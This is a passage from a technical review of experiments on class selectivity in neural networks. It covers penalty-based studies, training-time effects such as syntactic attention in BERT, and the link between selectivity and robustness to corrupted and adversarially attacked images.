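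The other check used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of one set of variables that correlate best with weighted sums of another. CCA ignores rotations, so the distance between a layer and a rotated copy of it is zero. Even networks that differ only in their seeds are some distance apart, however. Leavitt and Morcos measured that variation across the 190 pairs among 20 penalized networks and compared it with the distances in 400 pairs of one penalized and one unpenalized network. The distances between penalized and unpenalized networks grew with the penalty, and they were larger than those among penalized networks at every penalty strength in ResNet20 and at all but the weakest in ResNet18.

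The penalty must therefore have done more than rotate the representation. But CCA doesn't measure selectivity, so it cannot show that the other change was a loss of selectivity, or rule out that some selectivity also moved into combinations. The comparison also doesn't account for how much unpenalized networks vary. If they differ more from one another than penalized networks do, that alone would make the mixed pairs look further apart. The search for selective combinations is better evidence, at least for the earlier layers.

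### What a low or high index leaves open

A more basic worry is that the index may not track selectivity well. *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019) uses artificial units to show how it can fail. One unit responds to only a single image, and its index is 1, the same as for a unit that responds strongly to every image in one class and to nothing else. Another has an index of only 0.06 because it responds strongly to all ten classes, even though its response to one class is always slightly higher and a threshold could pick out that class without error.

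They also found that a unit often has a high index for more than one class. In two late layers of AlexNet, the average index was about 0.84 for units' preferred classes and about 0.82 for their second-ranked classes. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the images that activated it most came more often from a third class, orangutans.

The selectivity index also depends on the number of classes. Take a unit that responds at strength 1 to five classes and at 0 to the others. With 200 classes, as in Tiny ImageNet, its average response to the non-preferred classes is 4/199, or 0.02, and the index is 0.96. With ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, that average is 4/9, or 0.44, and the index is 0.38. A selectivity of 0.35 therefore describes rather different units on the two datasets.

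The unit that responds to five classes out of ten also shows that a unit with a low index can carry a lot of information. If all ten classes are equally common, knowing whether this unit is active halves the possibilities, which is 1 bit of information. A unit that responds to only one class has a perfect index of 1 but provides only 0.47 bits, because nine times out of ten it just rules out that class. Four units that each respond to a different set of five classes can give every class its own on-off pattern, and an output layer can identify the class from its pattern without error. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged a version of this weakness when they adopted the index, noting that a unit with a little information about every class would score low.

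In their 2020 follow-up, Gale and colleagues recommended measures from signal detection theory instead. One of them, informedness, is the share of a class's images that activate a unit above some threshold, minus the share of other images that do. The imagined dog unit from the opening section, which responded to 5 of 100 dogs and 10 of 10,000 other images, has an index of 0.96 but an informedness of 0.049. The artificial unit with an index of 0.06 has an informedness of 1. Informedness would be hard to use directly as a penalty, though, because it depends on counting images on either side of a threshold.

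The index also requires average activations that are never negative. If a unit averages 1.0 for one class and −0.5 for the rest, its index is 1.5 / 0.5, or 3, though the maximum should be 1. *Feature contamination* (2024) measures CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and avoids this problem by using absolute values in the denominator. But it also compares the preferred class with the average over all classes, including the preferred one, so its scores are not interchangeable with those of Leavitt and Morcos.

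Leavitt and Morcos also measured two quantities that were not in the loss: the precision measure from the opening section and mutual information, or how much can be learned about the class from a unit's activation. Both fell when they penalized selectivity. Adding a constant to all of a unit's activations would lower the selectivity index without changing either quantity, so the networks did not lower the index that way alone. Their single units became less informative about class. When Leavitt and Morcos encouraged selectivity instead, both measures rose in ResNet18, but in ResNet20 they stopped following the index reliably at large α, so a high index there is not a reliable measure of how selective the units were.

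A second penalty used d′, which measures how well a unit separates its preferred class from the others. This measure is the difference between the two average activations divided by the typical spread around them. For the unit with averages of 2.0 and 0.5, d′ is 3 if the standard deviation within each group is 0.5, and 0.5 if the standard deviation is 3. The selectivity index is 0.6 in both cases. Encouraging higher d′ quickly damaged accuracy, as encouraging selectivity had. Penalizing d′ did only modest damage but did not improve ResNet18's accuracy.

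### Testing the conclusion

Penalizing class selectivity in ResNet18 and ResNet20 showed that much of it was unnecessary for their ordinary accuracy. This result is well supported, because precision and mutual information fell along with the selectivity index.

It's less clear that networks can do without selective units altogether. A mean index of 0.07 would be possible if 5% of units scored 0.9 and the rest scored about 0.03. Training might well produce something like this, because the penalty treats a reduction in any unit in a layer equally, and reducing selectivity in the units that matter least does the least harm to performance. In the more extreme ResNet20 networks, the mean was 0.01, so at most about 1% of the units in an average layer could have an index near 1. But those networks were about 2 points less accurate than ordinary ones. Either losing the last of the selectivity lowered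 their accuracy, or so strong a penalty interfered with training in some other way.

A highly selective ResNet18 with 25% accuracy disproves strict sufficiency, which was already implausible. Leavitt and Morcos had in mind a weaker sense of sufficiency, in which increasing selectivity should improve accuracy or leave it unchanged. They found that it lowered accuracy, which counts against sufficiency in this sense too. This doesn't show that selective units are useless, or that a network wouldn't benefit from better detectors for some of its classes.

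One reason is that the penalty pushes every hidden layer to be selective for individual classes. Layers in the first part of a standard ResNet18 have 64 units each. If each unit responded to just one class, the layer would pass on nothing about at least 136 of the 200 classes. Early layers normally detect edges and textures that many classes share, and losing these features will harm the network even if class-selective units are valuable in later layers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because encouraging selectivity in only the last three layers also lowered accuracy immediately. Raising d′ also did harm, which is further evidence that the damage isn't just an artefact of the index. Together these results make a fairly strong case that pushing networks beyond their ordinary selectivity is a bad idea, at least with a penalty that treats all units alike.

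The claim that ordinary levels of selectivity are harmful has less support. It relies on the gain in accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, and therefore on the exclusion restriction. Many penalties improve accuracy on new images by discouraging a network from fitting its training set too closely. Tiny ImageNet leaves plenty of room for that kind of improvement, because it has only 450 training images per class after the validation images are removed, and an ordinary network reaches barely 52% accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos kept weight decay fixed throughout and did not report a placebo penalty, so another penalty of similar strength might have done as well. The selectivity penalty also slowed learning. At moderate strengths, ResNet18 took up to 51 passes through the training data to reach 95% of its best accuracy, compared with 35 for an ordinary network.

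The d′ result makes this explanation more plausible. Across the units of ResNet18, d′ and the selectivity index have a rank correlation of 0.83, so if selectivity itself were impairing performance, lowering d′ should probably have helped too. It didn't, which suggests that the gain may depend on something peculiar to the index penalty. Leavitt and Morcos added the d′ experiment after their October 2020 version, along with ResNet50 and the measurements of mutual information, but the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2021 still said that selectivity can impair performance.

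Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that their results cover only convolutional networks on benchmark image sets, but in their companion essay they draw a broader lesson, that class selectivity in single units "may be a red herring" for understanding how networks function. That doesn't follow from the training experiments, since an ordinary network may rely on selective units that a different network could do without. Ordinary training produced selective units in every network they tested, and they ask why this happens if networks don't need such units.

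## Timing: needed for learning or needed in the finished model

Networks may develop selective units because those units help them learn, even if the finished network could do without them. The units would then be like the wooden frame that supports a stone arch until the last stone is in place, after which the arch can stand without it.

A property of a network can likewise be needed for learning, so that training goes badly without it, or needed in the finished model, so that a trained network performs worse once it loses the property. A penalty of constant strength can't tell these apart. If penalized networks reach 60% accuracy instead of 70%, they may have lacked the property at a time when it would have helped them learn, or they may lack it now that they have to use it. Researchers can separate the two possibilities by switching the penalty on or off partway through training:

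| When the penalty applies | If needed only for learning | If needed only in the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Harm | Harm |
| Early, then released | Harm | Little or no harm |
| Late only | Little or no harm | Harm |

Penalizing the property late in training differs from ablation because the network keeps training and can adapt. If the penalty doesn't hurt performance, the network could do without the property by then.

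An early penalty does lasting harm only if the network can't later learn what it missed. A stretch of training when missed learning can't be made up later is called a critical period, a term from neuroscience. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reported that corrupting a network's training data early on permanently lowered its performance. Later research confirmed that critical periods come early but, according to *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025), did not identify the epoch (one pass through the training data) in which they occur.

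### The early spike in selectivity

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for such a window for class selectivity in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. The team included Leavitt and Morcos, who had kept their penalty constant in nearly all their earlier experiments. The team trained ten copies of ResNet-50 for 90 epochs on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and computed the selectivity index after every epoch. ResNet-50 has four groups of layers, or modules, which the team numbered from 4 (nearest the input) to 7 (nearest the output).

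Selectivity rose sharply in every module during the first epoch. In modules 4 to 6 it then fell for three to five epochs before levelling off, at about 0.2 to 0.3 in modules 4 and 5 and about 0.4 in module 6. In module 7 it stayed high, at about 0.7.

The researchers also removed units at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In modules 4 and 6, this did more damage in the early epochs than later, while the pattern in module 5 was less clear. But removing units at random did more damage than removing the most selective units first, at every epoch and in all three modules.

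Ranadive and colleagues speculate that the spike is a crude shortcut. In the first few epochs, early and late modules have very similar representations, which suggests that the network behaves almost like a single linear layer. Late layers could then take rough class information straight from selective units in early layers.

### Suppressing the spike

They next applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to modules 4 to 6, leaving out module 7 because layers near the output have to be selective. As before, a negative strength discourages selectivity. Most of these runs lasted 20 epochs, and the main comparison used five seeds.

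| Strength | Epochs with the penalty | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | From 0 onward | Little difference |
| −5 | From 0 onward | Worse than starting at epoch 5 |
| −10 or −20 | From 0 onward | Much worse than starting at epoch 5 |
| −20 | From 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | Close to an ordinary network |
| −20 | First four only | Recovered by epoch 20 |
| +1 or +5, all modules | First one or first four | Worse |
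| +10 or +20 | First four only | Much worse |

A network trained under the −20 penalty from the start still hadn't recovered after 60 epochs. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the early rise in selectivity is essential to successful training, and that the first epoch is the critical one.

The late-penalty results are good evidence that networks don't need much selectivity in these modules after the first epoch. A strength of −20 was almost harmless here, while Leavitt and Morcos saw serious damage beyond about −1 to −5. Much of that difference may come from sparing module 7 rather than from timing, because Leavitt and Morcos penalized every hidden layer, including those nearest the output.

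The claim that the first epoch is critical is harder to accept, because the network that trained under the penalty for four epochs recovered. Those four epochs cover most of the spike, so the network can't have needed selectivity then. The failed networks never trained without the penalty. To find out what they needed, one could apply the penalty for four epochs, lift it for one and then reapply it. If the network then did well, and selectivity rose before accuracy during the epoch without the penalty, that would be much better evidence that learning depends on a burst of selectivity.

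Recovery is easy to miss if an experiment ends too soon. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) suppressed the leading directions of learning in a small transformer but stopped training at 10,000 steps, so it doesn't show whether the suppressed models would have recovered with more training.

### A general disruption?

A strong penalty at the start of training might do harm whatever property it targets. At a strength of −20, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss, about as much as guessing at random among 1,000 classes. For an untrained network, keeping selectivity down therefore affects the loss at least as much as learning the task.

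Several results fit this explanation. Increasing selectivity also did harm, whereas a network with too little of a useful property should benefit from slightly more. Ranadive and colleagues infer that networks naturally learn roughly the right amount. That is possible, but a penalty that disrupts training would also do harm in both directions. Changing selectivity in either direction also made the network predict a few classes too often during the first epochs, although this check used only two networks.

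Other kinds of regularization are sensitive to timing too. *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (2019) found that weight decay and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) affect early learning but make little difference near the end of training. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports critical periods in networks whose layers only multiply and add. So it is not unusual for a penalty to matter only if it begins in the first epoch, and its timing alone is little evidence about selectivity.

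The disruption explanation also has a weakness. By epoch 5 the task loss has fallen a long way, so the same penalty is larger relative to it, yet the penalty hardly affects accuracy. A trained network may be more robust because it already has useful features and can reduce their selectivity with small adjustments. A placebo penalty of similar strength, introduced at epoch 0 in some runs and at epoch 1 in others, would help distinguish disruption from a specific need for selectivity. Without that test, disruption seems to me at least as likely.

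The result at −1 suggests that networks tolerate mild pressure against selectivity even in the first epoch. If they do need some selectivity that early, it must be an amount that only a much stronger penalty removes.

### Are selective units a vestige?

Ranadive and colleagues call the selective units in early and middle layers of a finished network a vestige, like the human tailbone. The comparison implies that the units were useful early in training and are dispensable now, and also that they exist in the finished network because of that early usefulness.

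Judging by their results for smaller networks, the final selectivity is probably not left over from the spike. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, selectivity spiked only in modules 6 and 7, yet modules 4 and 5 ended up about as selective as the same modules in ResNet-50, which did have a spike. Something in ordinary training seems to keep selectivity at that level.

Selectivity may come along with something else that the network needs. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied the similar puzzle of why transformers that predict the next item in a sequence often compute features that don't help with that item. A feature can arise because it will help with later items, or because the network uses the same weights at every position and the feature is useful at some other position. Rofin and colleagues trained small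 networks with one or both of these routes blocked. When both were blocked, the networks represented the apparently useless features much less reliably. So these features had a use, rather than being vestiges, but an observer who looked at only one prediction would miss it.

Nobody has done the equivalent experiment for class selectivity. A simple test of the vestige claim would be to suppress the spike for four epochs, then remove the penalty and measure the network's selectivity at the end of training. If selectivity in the finished network is a vestige of the spike, most of it should be missing.

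### Syntactic attention in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed staged experiment on a language model. The experiment used BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in words hidden from a text. Transformers move information between words through attention heads. For each word, a head assigns weights that determine how much information that word takes from each of the others.

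Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammar. In "the old dog chased cats", one head might link the object "cats" to its verb "chased", and another might link "old" to "dog". Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure (SAS). To measure it, they find the best head for each grammatical relation and use its strongest attention weight to guess which word a given word depends on. The score is the proportion of correct guesses.

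SAS appears abruptly, during a steep drop in the loss that lasts 20,000 to 30,000 training steps. Shortly afterwards, the model's grammar improves. The researchers measured grammar with BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs such as "these patients do respect themselves" and "these patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5.

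This order of events suggests that grammar depends on SAS, but a comparison across networks does not. Among 25 BERT models that differed only in their seeds, those with more SAS had neither lower loss nor better grammar. So Chen and colleagues added a penalty:

loss = task loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

For each linked pair, the penalty is the sum of the largest attention weights in each direction across all heads and layers. A positive λ suppresses SAS and a negative λ promotes it, which is the opposite of the sign convention in the selectivity experiments. The researchers compared ordinary training with three alternatives, using three seeds for each. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model gets some further training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

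| Training | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| SAS promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| SAS suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| SAS suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the property throughout training made the model worse on every measure. Promoting it throughout training lowered the loss at first, but later left it even higher than suppression did, and the model's grammar didn't improve. Suppressing the property only briefly gave a slightly lower loss than ordinary training.

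### A competing strategy

Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit of briefly suppressing SAS to competition between strategies. When SAS was suppressed, the loss began to fall steeply at around 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training. They infer that the model had found another way to predict words, one that SAS would otherwise have crowded out.

The researchers think this strategy relies more on the general content of a passage than on nearby grammar. The suppressed model improved first at predicting words from long stretches of context and later from short ones. Its attention also depended less on how close a word was, although it still concentrated on a few words. They note that attention weights are an imperfect guide to which words a model uses, so this description is tentative.

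The effect of a temporary penalty depended heavily on when it ended. If it ended well before the alternative strategy took hold, SAS appeared quickly and more strongly than usual. If it ended well afterwards, SAS never showed its usual spike, but the damage to performance was limited. Ending the penalty during the transition gave the worst results on loss, GLUE and BLiMP. The pattern was similar when the researchers measured every model exactly 50,000 steps after the penalty ended, so models whose penalty ended later weren't worse just because they had had less time to recover.

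Changing the penalty during training may do harm by itself, which complicates all staged experiments. Models released from suppression mid-transition did worse than models suppressed for longer, so time without SAS can't fully explain their results. A researcher who had tested only that release point might have concluded that early SAS was indispensable.

The study is ambiguous about whether it found a critical period. The main text suggests that one ends when the alternative strategy appears, since SAS no longer develops normally after that. An appendix says that the term doesn't apply, because the model learns the suppressed behaviour as soon as it can. Each description seems right for a different length of suppression.

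The gain from brief suppression is also fragile. Chen and colleagues ended suppression at 3,000 steps because that gave the lowest loss at 100,000 steps, then compared that same loss with the loss from ordinary training. The difference was only 0.02, and choosing the best of several stopping points tends to exaggerate it. By 300,000 steps, both versions had a loss of 1.55. Early suppression may speed up learning, but there is no sign that it leads to a better finished model.

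### How necessary is "necessary"?

According to the study's abstract, SAS is necessary for the development of grammatical capabilities. With SAS constantly suppressed, the model scored 0.67 on BLiMP, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary model. Guessing scores 0.5, so the suppressed model achieved about 70% of the ordinary model's gain over chance (17 of 24 points). The loss is substantial, but the suppressed model clearly learned a good deal of grammar.

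Longer training strengthens the case for necessity. At 300,000 steps the ordinary model scored 0.75 on BLiMP and the suppressed model scored 0.62, so the suppressed model's gain over chance was about half the ordinary model's. The suppressed model's grammar got worse between the two measurements even though its loss improved from 2.02 to 1.76. But at both points the gap between the models' BLiMP scores is slightly less than twice its standard error, so three seeds don't establish the size of the gap very precisely.

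As further evidence, Chen and colleagues point out that grammar consistently improved after SAS appeared, even when the penalty had changed when SAS appeared. This makes a coincidence unlikely, but the penalty might also delay a related property, and they accept that the true cause might be something closely associated with SAS. They also concede that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the abilities that depend on SAS.

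BERT learns grammar less well when a penalty discourages SAS throughout training, but this doesn't show when SAS is needed. Suppressing SAS for the first 3,000 steps shows that it isn't needed at the start. The researchers never introduced the penalty late in training, which would have tested whether an established model could learn to work without SAS. The best evidence on finished models is an earlier ablation result they cite, that removing specialised heads does more damage than removing others.

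### Newer experiments and better controls

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Less Is More*, ran a staged experiment with several controls that the earlier studies lacked. They suspected that the upper layers of language models start to focus attention sharply on a few words before the lower layers have learned stable features. They cut the learning rate to a quarter of its normal value for the weights that determine where the upper layers attend, rather than adding a penalty. They restored it about 4% of the way through training, once the lower layers had begun to attend to earlier copies of the same word.

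In a 270-million-parameter model, this lowered the final perplexity from 26.80 to 26.30, averaged over three seeds. Perplexity is a transformation of the loss, so lower is better. In a 700-million-parameter model, the improvement was smaller, from 18.23 to 18.10. Like Chen and colleagues' gain, the improvement might shrink with longer training.

Slower learning in general doesn't seem to be the explanation, since halving the learning rate for the whole network raised perplexity to 31.42. But that change affected every weight throughout training, so it's a poor comparison for a brief change to a few weights. A closer control would slow a different group of weights during the same early period.

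Another control tested the effect of sharp attention directly. Zhu and colleagues restored the normal learning rate and added a penalty on sharp attention, which they removed by the same rule. They measured sharpness by entropy, which is higher when attention is more spread out. The penalty raised early entropy from 0.62 to 0.80 but improved perplexity by only 0.06. Slower learning raised entropy to 0.97 and improved perplexity by 0.59 in the same comparison. The penalty's smaller effect on entropy is unlikely to explain this gap, because a separate run that only halved the learning rate of the chosen weights raised entropy to a similar level, 0.84, and still improved perplexity by about 0.37. Most of the benefit must therefore come from something other than less sharp attention, at least as entropy measures it.

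The timing also changed what the finished model depended on. Disabling the same attention weights at the end of training raised perplexity by 146 in the ordinary model, but by only 17 in the model that had learned them more slowly. The second model was also slightly better overall. A large ablation effect may therefore partly reflect the order in which a network learned things.

Researchers can also set part of a network directly during training. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer transformers to label handwritten characters after seeing two labelled examples. The networks first learned to copy the label from the matching example. Later they relied on labels stored in their weights and used the examples only to narrow the options to two.

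The later strategy, recall, also helped the early one, copying, although copying seems like the more natural stepping stone. Networks trained on data that only copying could solve got stuck for a long time, but copying emerged quickly when the researchers fixed the second layer at weights from a network that had finished ordinary training and now relied on recall. Second-layer weights from a network trained only on data suited to recall also helped, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences. The same component can therefore be useful for learning at one stage of its development and useless at another, which an experiment with a single release point could easily miss.

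An internal state that the finished model needs can be harmful while the model is learning. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave language models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Early in training, the models go through a phase of preferring "John". In a model with 160 million parameters, the researchers disrupted the internal state at the second "John". This raised the score of the right name relative to the wrong one by 0.95 at step 2,000, but lowered it by 4.12 at the end of training. They ablated the state at different checkpoints and did not change the training itself. Which components matter can also change after a model has learned a skill. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), the set of neurons responsible for matching verbs to their subjects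 kept shrinking while performance stayed the same.

Simulated brain circuits provide the clearest example of a property that helps learning and is then no longer needed. *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* (2026) compares networks with and without a model of one type of brain cell. Networks without these cells were less likely to learn the task, but those that did learn it were as accurate as successful networks with the cells. An experiment that reported only the accuracy of successful networks would therefore have found no effect. Of the networks that learned with the cells, 80% kept their full performance after losing them.

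Adding a property early can also help if the solution requires it. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), small transformers made almost no progress in 10,000 steps on a task with a known correct attention pattern. When the researchers biased attention towards that pattern, the networks learned the task in under 1,000 steps. Extra selectivity never had this effect in Ranadive and colleagues' experiments, which is some evidence against a special role for selectivity in early learning. The evidence isn't decisive, because their penalty encouraged selectivity for any class in any unit, whether or not the network could use it.

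## Robustness: selectivity, sparsity and misleading protection

A property that makes little difference to accuracy on clean photographs may still matter when the photographs are blurry or have been altered to fool the network. Average-case robustness is a network's accuracy under natural corruptions such as blur, fog or noise. Worst-case robustness is its accuracy under changes optimised to cause errors, which are often too small for people to notice. In image classifiers, lowering class selectivity appears to improve average-case robustness but reduce worst-case robustness, so whether selectivity matters, and whether it helps or hurts, depends on what a researcher measures.

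### Corrupted photographs

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, used their selectivity penalty to train ResNet18 and ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet and ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, then tested the networks on corrupted photographs. The corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet has 15 kinds of corruption at five severities each. Averaged over all of them, an ordinary ResNet18 classified 13.5% of images correctly, while one trained at α = −2, which strongly discourages selectivity, classified 17% correctly. Discouraging selectivity raised accuracy for all 15 kinds of corruption in ResNet18, for 14 of 15 in ResNet50 and for 14 of 19 in ResNet20.

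The penalty also raises ResNet18's accuracy on clean images, which might explain the gain on corrupted ones. Leavitt and Morcos therefore divided each network's corrupted accuracy by its clean accuracy, and lower selectivity still helped. Their earlier clean results allow a rough estimate of the improvement. An ordinary ResNet18 scored 51.6% on clean images, so it kept about 26% of its accuracy under corruption. The penalised network kept about 32% if it scored 53.6% on clean images, as ResNet18 did at α = −1. In an earlier version of the study, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), they reported that the ratio improved for 12 of the 15 kinds of corruption.

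The ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy can mislead when clean accuracy is close to chance. On CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%, suppose one network falls from 90% to 66% under corruption and another falls from 20% to 15%. The first keeps 73% of its accuracy and the second keeps 75%, so the less accurate network looks slightly more robust. Measured from the 10% baseline, the first keeps 70% and the second 50%. Leavitt and Morcos attribute the high ratios of their most selective networks to this floor effect. ResNet18's raw accuracy on corrupted images changed little as selectivity increased up to α = 1, then declined.

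The corrupted Tiny ImageNet images also come from different photographs than the clean test set. Some of the drop from 51.6% to 13.5% may therefore come from the change of photographs, and the penalty may have helped partly with that. The ResNet20 results are stronger evidence because the corrupted images are altered copies of the ordinary test images. Lower selectivity improved accuracy on the altered copies without improving it on the originals. But Leavitt and Morcos again reported no test with a placebo penalty.

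### Attacks on selective networks

The two attacks in the study need access to the network's gradients, which measure how the loss changes as each pixel changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradients to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradients after each one, and keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value.

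Under very weak attacks, the networks with the best clean accuracy still did best. But under stronger attacks, the more selective ResNet18 and ResNet50 networks were consistently more accurate. ResNet20 showed the same pattern, except in its two most selective versions. Clean accuracy can't explain the advantage of highly selective networks, because theirs was lower.

The third test used ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. On the 74 classes it shares with Tiny ImageNet, the networks' accuracy was about the same at every penalty strength, unlike in the first two tests.

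The PGD attack may have been too weak to be conclusive. Leavitt and Morcos allowed each pixel to change by up to 16/255 of the brightness range, but in steps of 0.0001. An attack starting from the original image would need more than 600 steps to reach that limit. The 40 steps in their later analyses would change a pixel by at most 0.004, or about 1/255.

### Gradient masking

A network that withstands an attack may still be vulnerable, because the attack may just be a poor one. One common reason attacks fail is gradient masking, in which harmful changes to the image exist but the network's gradients don't lead the attacker to them.

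Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, tried to make gradients useless to attackers. They replaced the ReLU with k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), an activation function that keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. They made k a fixed share of each layer's units, so a smaller share gives sparser activations.

Suppose a layer produces activations of 3.0, 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5, and k is 2. The layer passes on 3.0 and 2.0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third activation to 2.1, the layer passes on 3.0 and 2.1 instead. Suppose also that a unit in the next layer gives the second activation a weight of 5 and the third a weight of −5. Their combined contribution then jumps from 10 to −10.5. With a ReLU, which would pass on both activations, it would change only from 0.5 to −0.5.

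Such jumps occur close to almost any image, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to what happens a short distance away. They are much rarer as the weights change, so the network can still learn, although training slows down when fewer than about a fifth of the units stay active. Networks with k-WTA resisted every gradient-based attack in the study better than ReLU networks did, and sparser activations usually gave more protection. These results seemed to show that sparsity makes networks robust.

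Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then attacked k-WTA and twelve other published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), tailoring an attack to each. They circumvented all thirteen, reducing accuracy far below what the original studies had reported. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), which examined k-WTA again, reports that their attack on it used 400 steps of PGD and a form of averaging to estimate the gradients better. Averaging helps because the gradient at a single point can be uninformative even when the loss at several nearby points shows the direction in which it rises.

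The apparent benefit of sparsity therefore came largely from a flaw in how the researchers measured robustness. k-WTA makes activations sparse, but it also makes the network's output jump, and these jumps alone are enough to defeat an ordinary gradient attack. A fairer test of sparsity would train the network with a penalty that makes activations equally sparse without introducing jumps, then attack it with methods that don't rely on its gradients.

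The same problem affects older evidence. Leavitt and Morcos cite stochastic activation pruning, a 2018 defence that switches off units at random, as a sign that sparser activations improve worst-case robustness. But Xiao and colleagues list it among defences that attackers could defeat by averaging gradients over several runs.

Leavitt and Morcos checked their networks for gradient masking. They created attacks using ordinary networks and tried the altered images on the penalised ones, so the attacks didn't use the gradients of the network being tested. Highly selective networks still resisted strong attacks better than unselective ones. They cautiously conclude that masking doesn't fully explain the result.

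An attack can also fail to transfer because two networks work differently. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) trained small networks on artificial data and found that about 98% of attacks transferred between networks that had arranged their features alike, compared with 5% when the arrangements varied freely. Highly selective networks may therefore have resisted attacks built for ordinary networks because they represent images differently. Unselective networks presumably differ from ordinary ones too, yet they were more vulnerable, so the transfer test still provides some evidence. The evidence that low selectivity makes networks easier to attack is better than the evidence that high selectivity protects them, because masking can hide a weakness but can't create one.

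### Measured explanations

To explain the trade-off, Leavitt and Morcos looked at what else changed with selectivity. One possible factor was the input-output Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes as each pixel changes. Its overall size was smaller in more selective networks, so a small change to the image affected their outputs less.

A small Jacobian doesn't guarantee robustness, however. Suppose the correct class scores 4 points above the runner-up, and an attack can close that gap by 2 points for each unit of change to the image, so it needs 2 units. Halving every score halves both the gap and the Jacobian, so the attack still needs 2 units. Very selective networks are less accurate and may well have smaller gaps between their scores, so researchers would need to measure those gaps too.

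Leavitt and Morcos also found that in selective networks, units' sensitivity to small changes varied more from one image to the next and, in most layers, from one unit to another. They suggest that units with more consistent sensitivity are easier for an attacker to exploit.

Another candidate was dimensionality, measured as the number of independent directions that capture 95% of the variation in a layer's activations, divided by the total number of directions. In ResNet18's early layers and throughout ResNet20, less selective networks had higher-dimensional representations. The difference between each image's clean and perturbed activations was also higher-dimensional in less selective networks, and in early layers its dimensionality was higher for attacks than for natural corruptions.

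High dimensionality can't be the whole explanation, because corruptions also caused higher-dimensional changes in the less selective networks, yet those networks were more robust to corruptions. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that attacks, unlike corruptions, target the directions that matter for the network's decision. That is plausible, but they did not measure which directions matter.

The experiments changed selectivity but only measured the Jacobian and dimensionality. Selectivity could have affected these and robustness separately. To find out whether selectivity affects robustness through dimensionality, researchers would have to change dimensionality while holding selectivity steady, or the reverse. They would have to do the same for the Jacobian, and penalties for controlling it already exist.

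### Does causation run both ways?

Leavitt and Morcos claim that the causal relationship between selectivity and robustness is "bidirectional", because two methods of training for robustness also changed selectivity. AugMix trains a network on randomly altered copies of its images and encourages consistent answers across the copies. It lowered selectivity about as much as a penalty with α between −0.1 and −0.2. PGD training, in which the network learns from attacked images, raised selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos infer that improving average-case robustness lowers selectivity and that improving worst-case robustness raises it.

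But both methods affect robustness only indirectly, by changing the training data and therefore the weights, which also determine selectivity. Robustness describes how the trained weights perform on altered images, and selectivity describes how they respond to clean ones. The experiments give no reason to think that one produced the other.

A common cause would give the same pattern. Let s stand for how much a network relies on features that many classes share, such as outlines, and suppose that

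selectivity = 0.45 − 0.1 × s

corrupted accuracy (%) = 10 + 3.5 × s

In these invented equations, selectivity and robustness both depend on s, and neither affects the other. An ordinary network has s = 1, which gives a selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 13.5%. A selectivity penalty that raises s to 2 gives 0.25 and 17%, which could be mistaken for evidence that selectivity affects robustness. AugMix, if it raises s to 1.2, gives 0.33 and 14.2%, which could be mistaken for evidence that robustness affects selectivity. A researcher could reveal the first mistake by lowering selectivity without changing s and finding that robustness stayed the same.

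PGD training left many units dead, and a dead unit has a selectivity of 0. Selectivity rose steadily with attack strength only after Leavitt and Morcos removed dead units from the average. But the average over surviving units can rise without any unit becoming more selective. For example, if three units have selectivities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the least selective one dies, the average rises from 0.30 to 0.35. Researchers can't compare the same units with and without PGD training, because the networks learn different units, but they could at least check whether less selective units are more likely to die during training.

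### Single-meaning features and wrong labels

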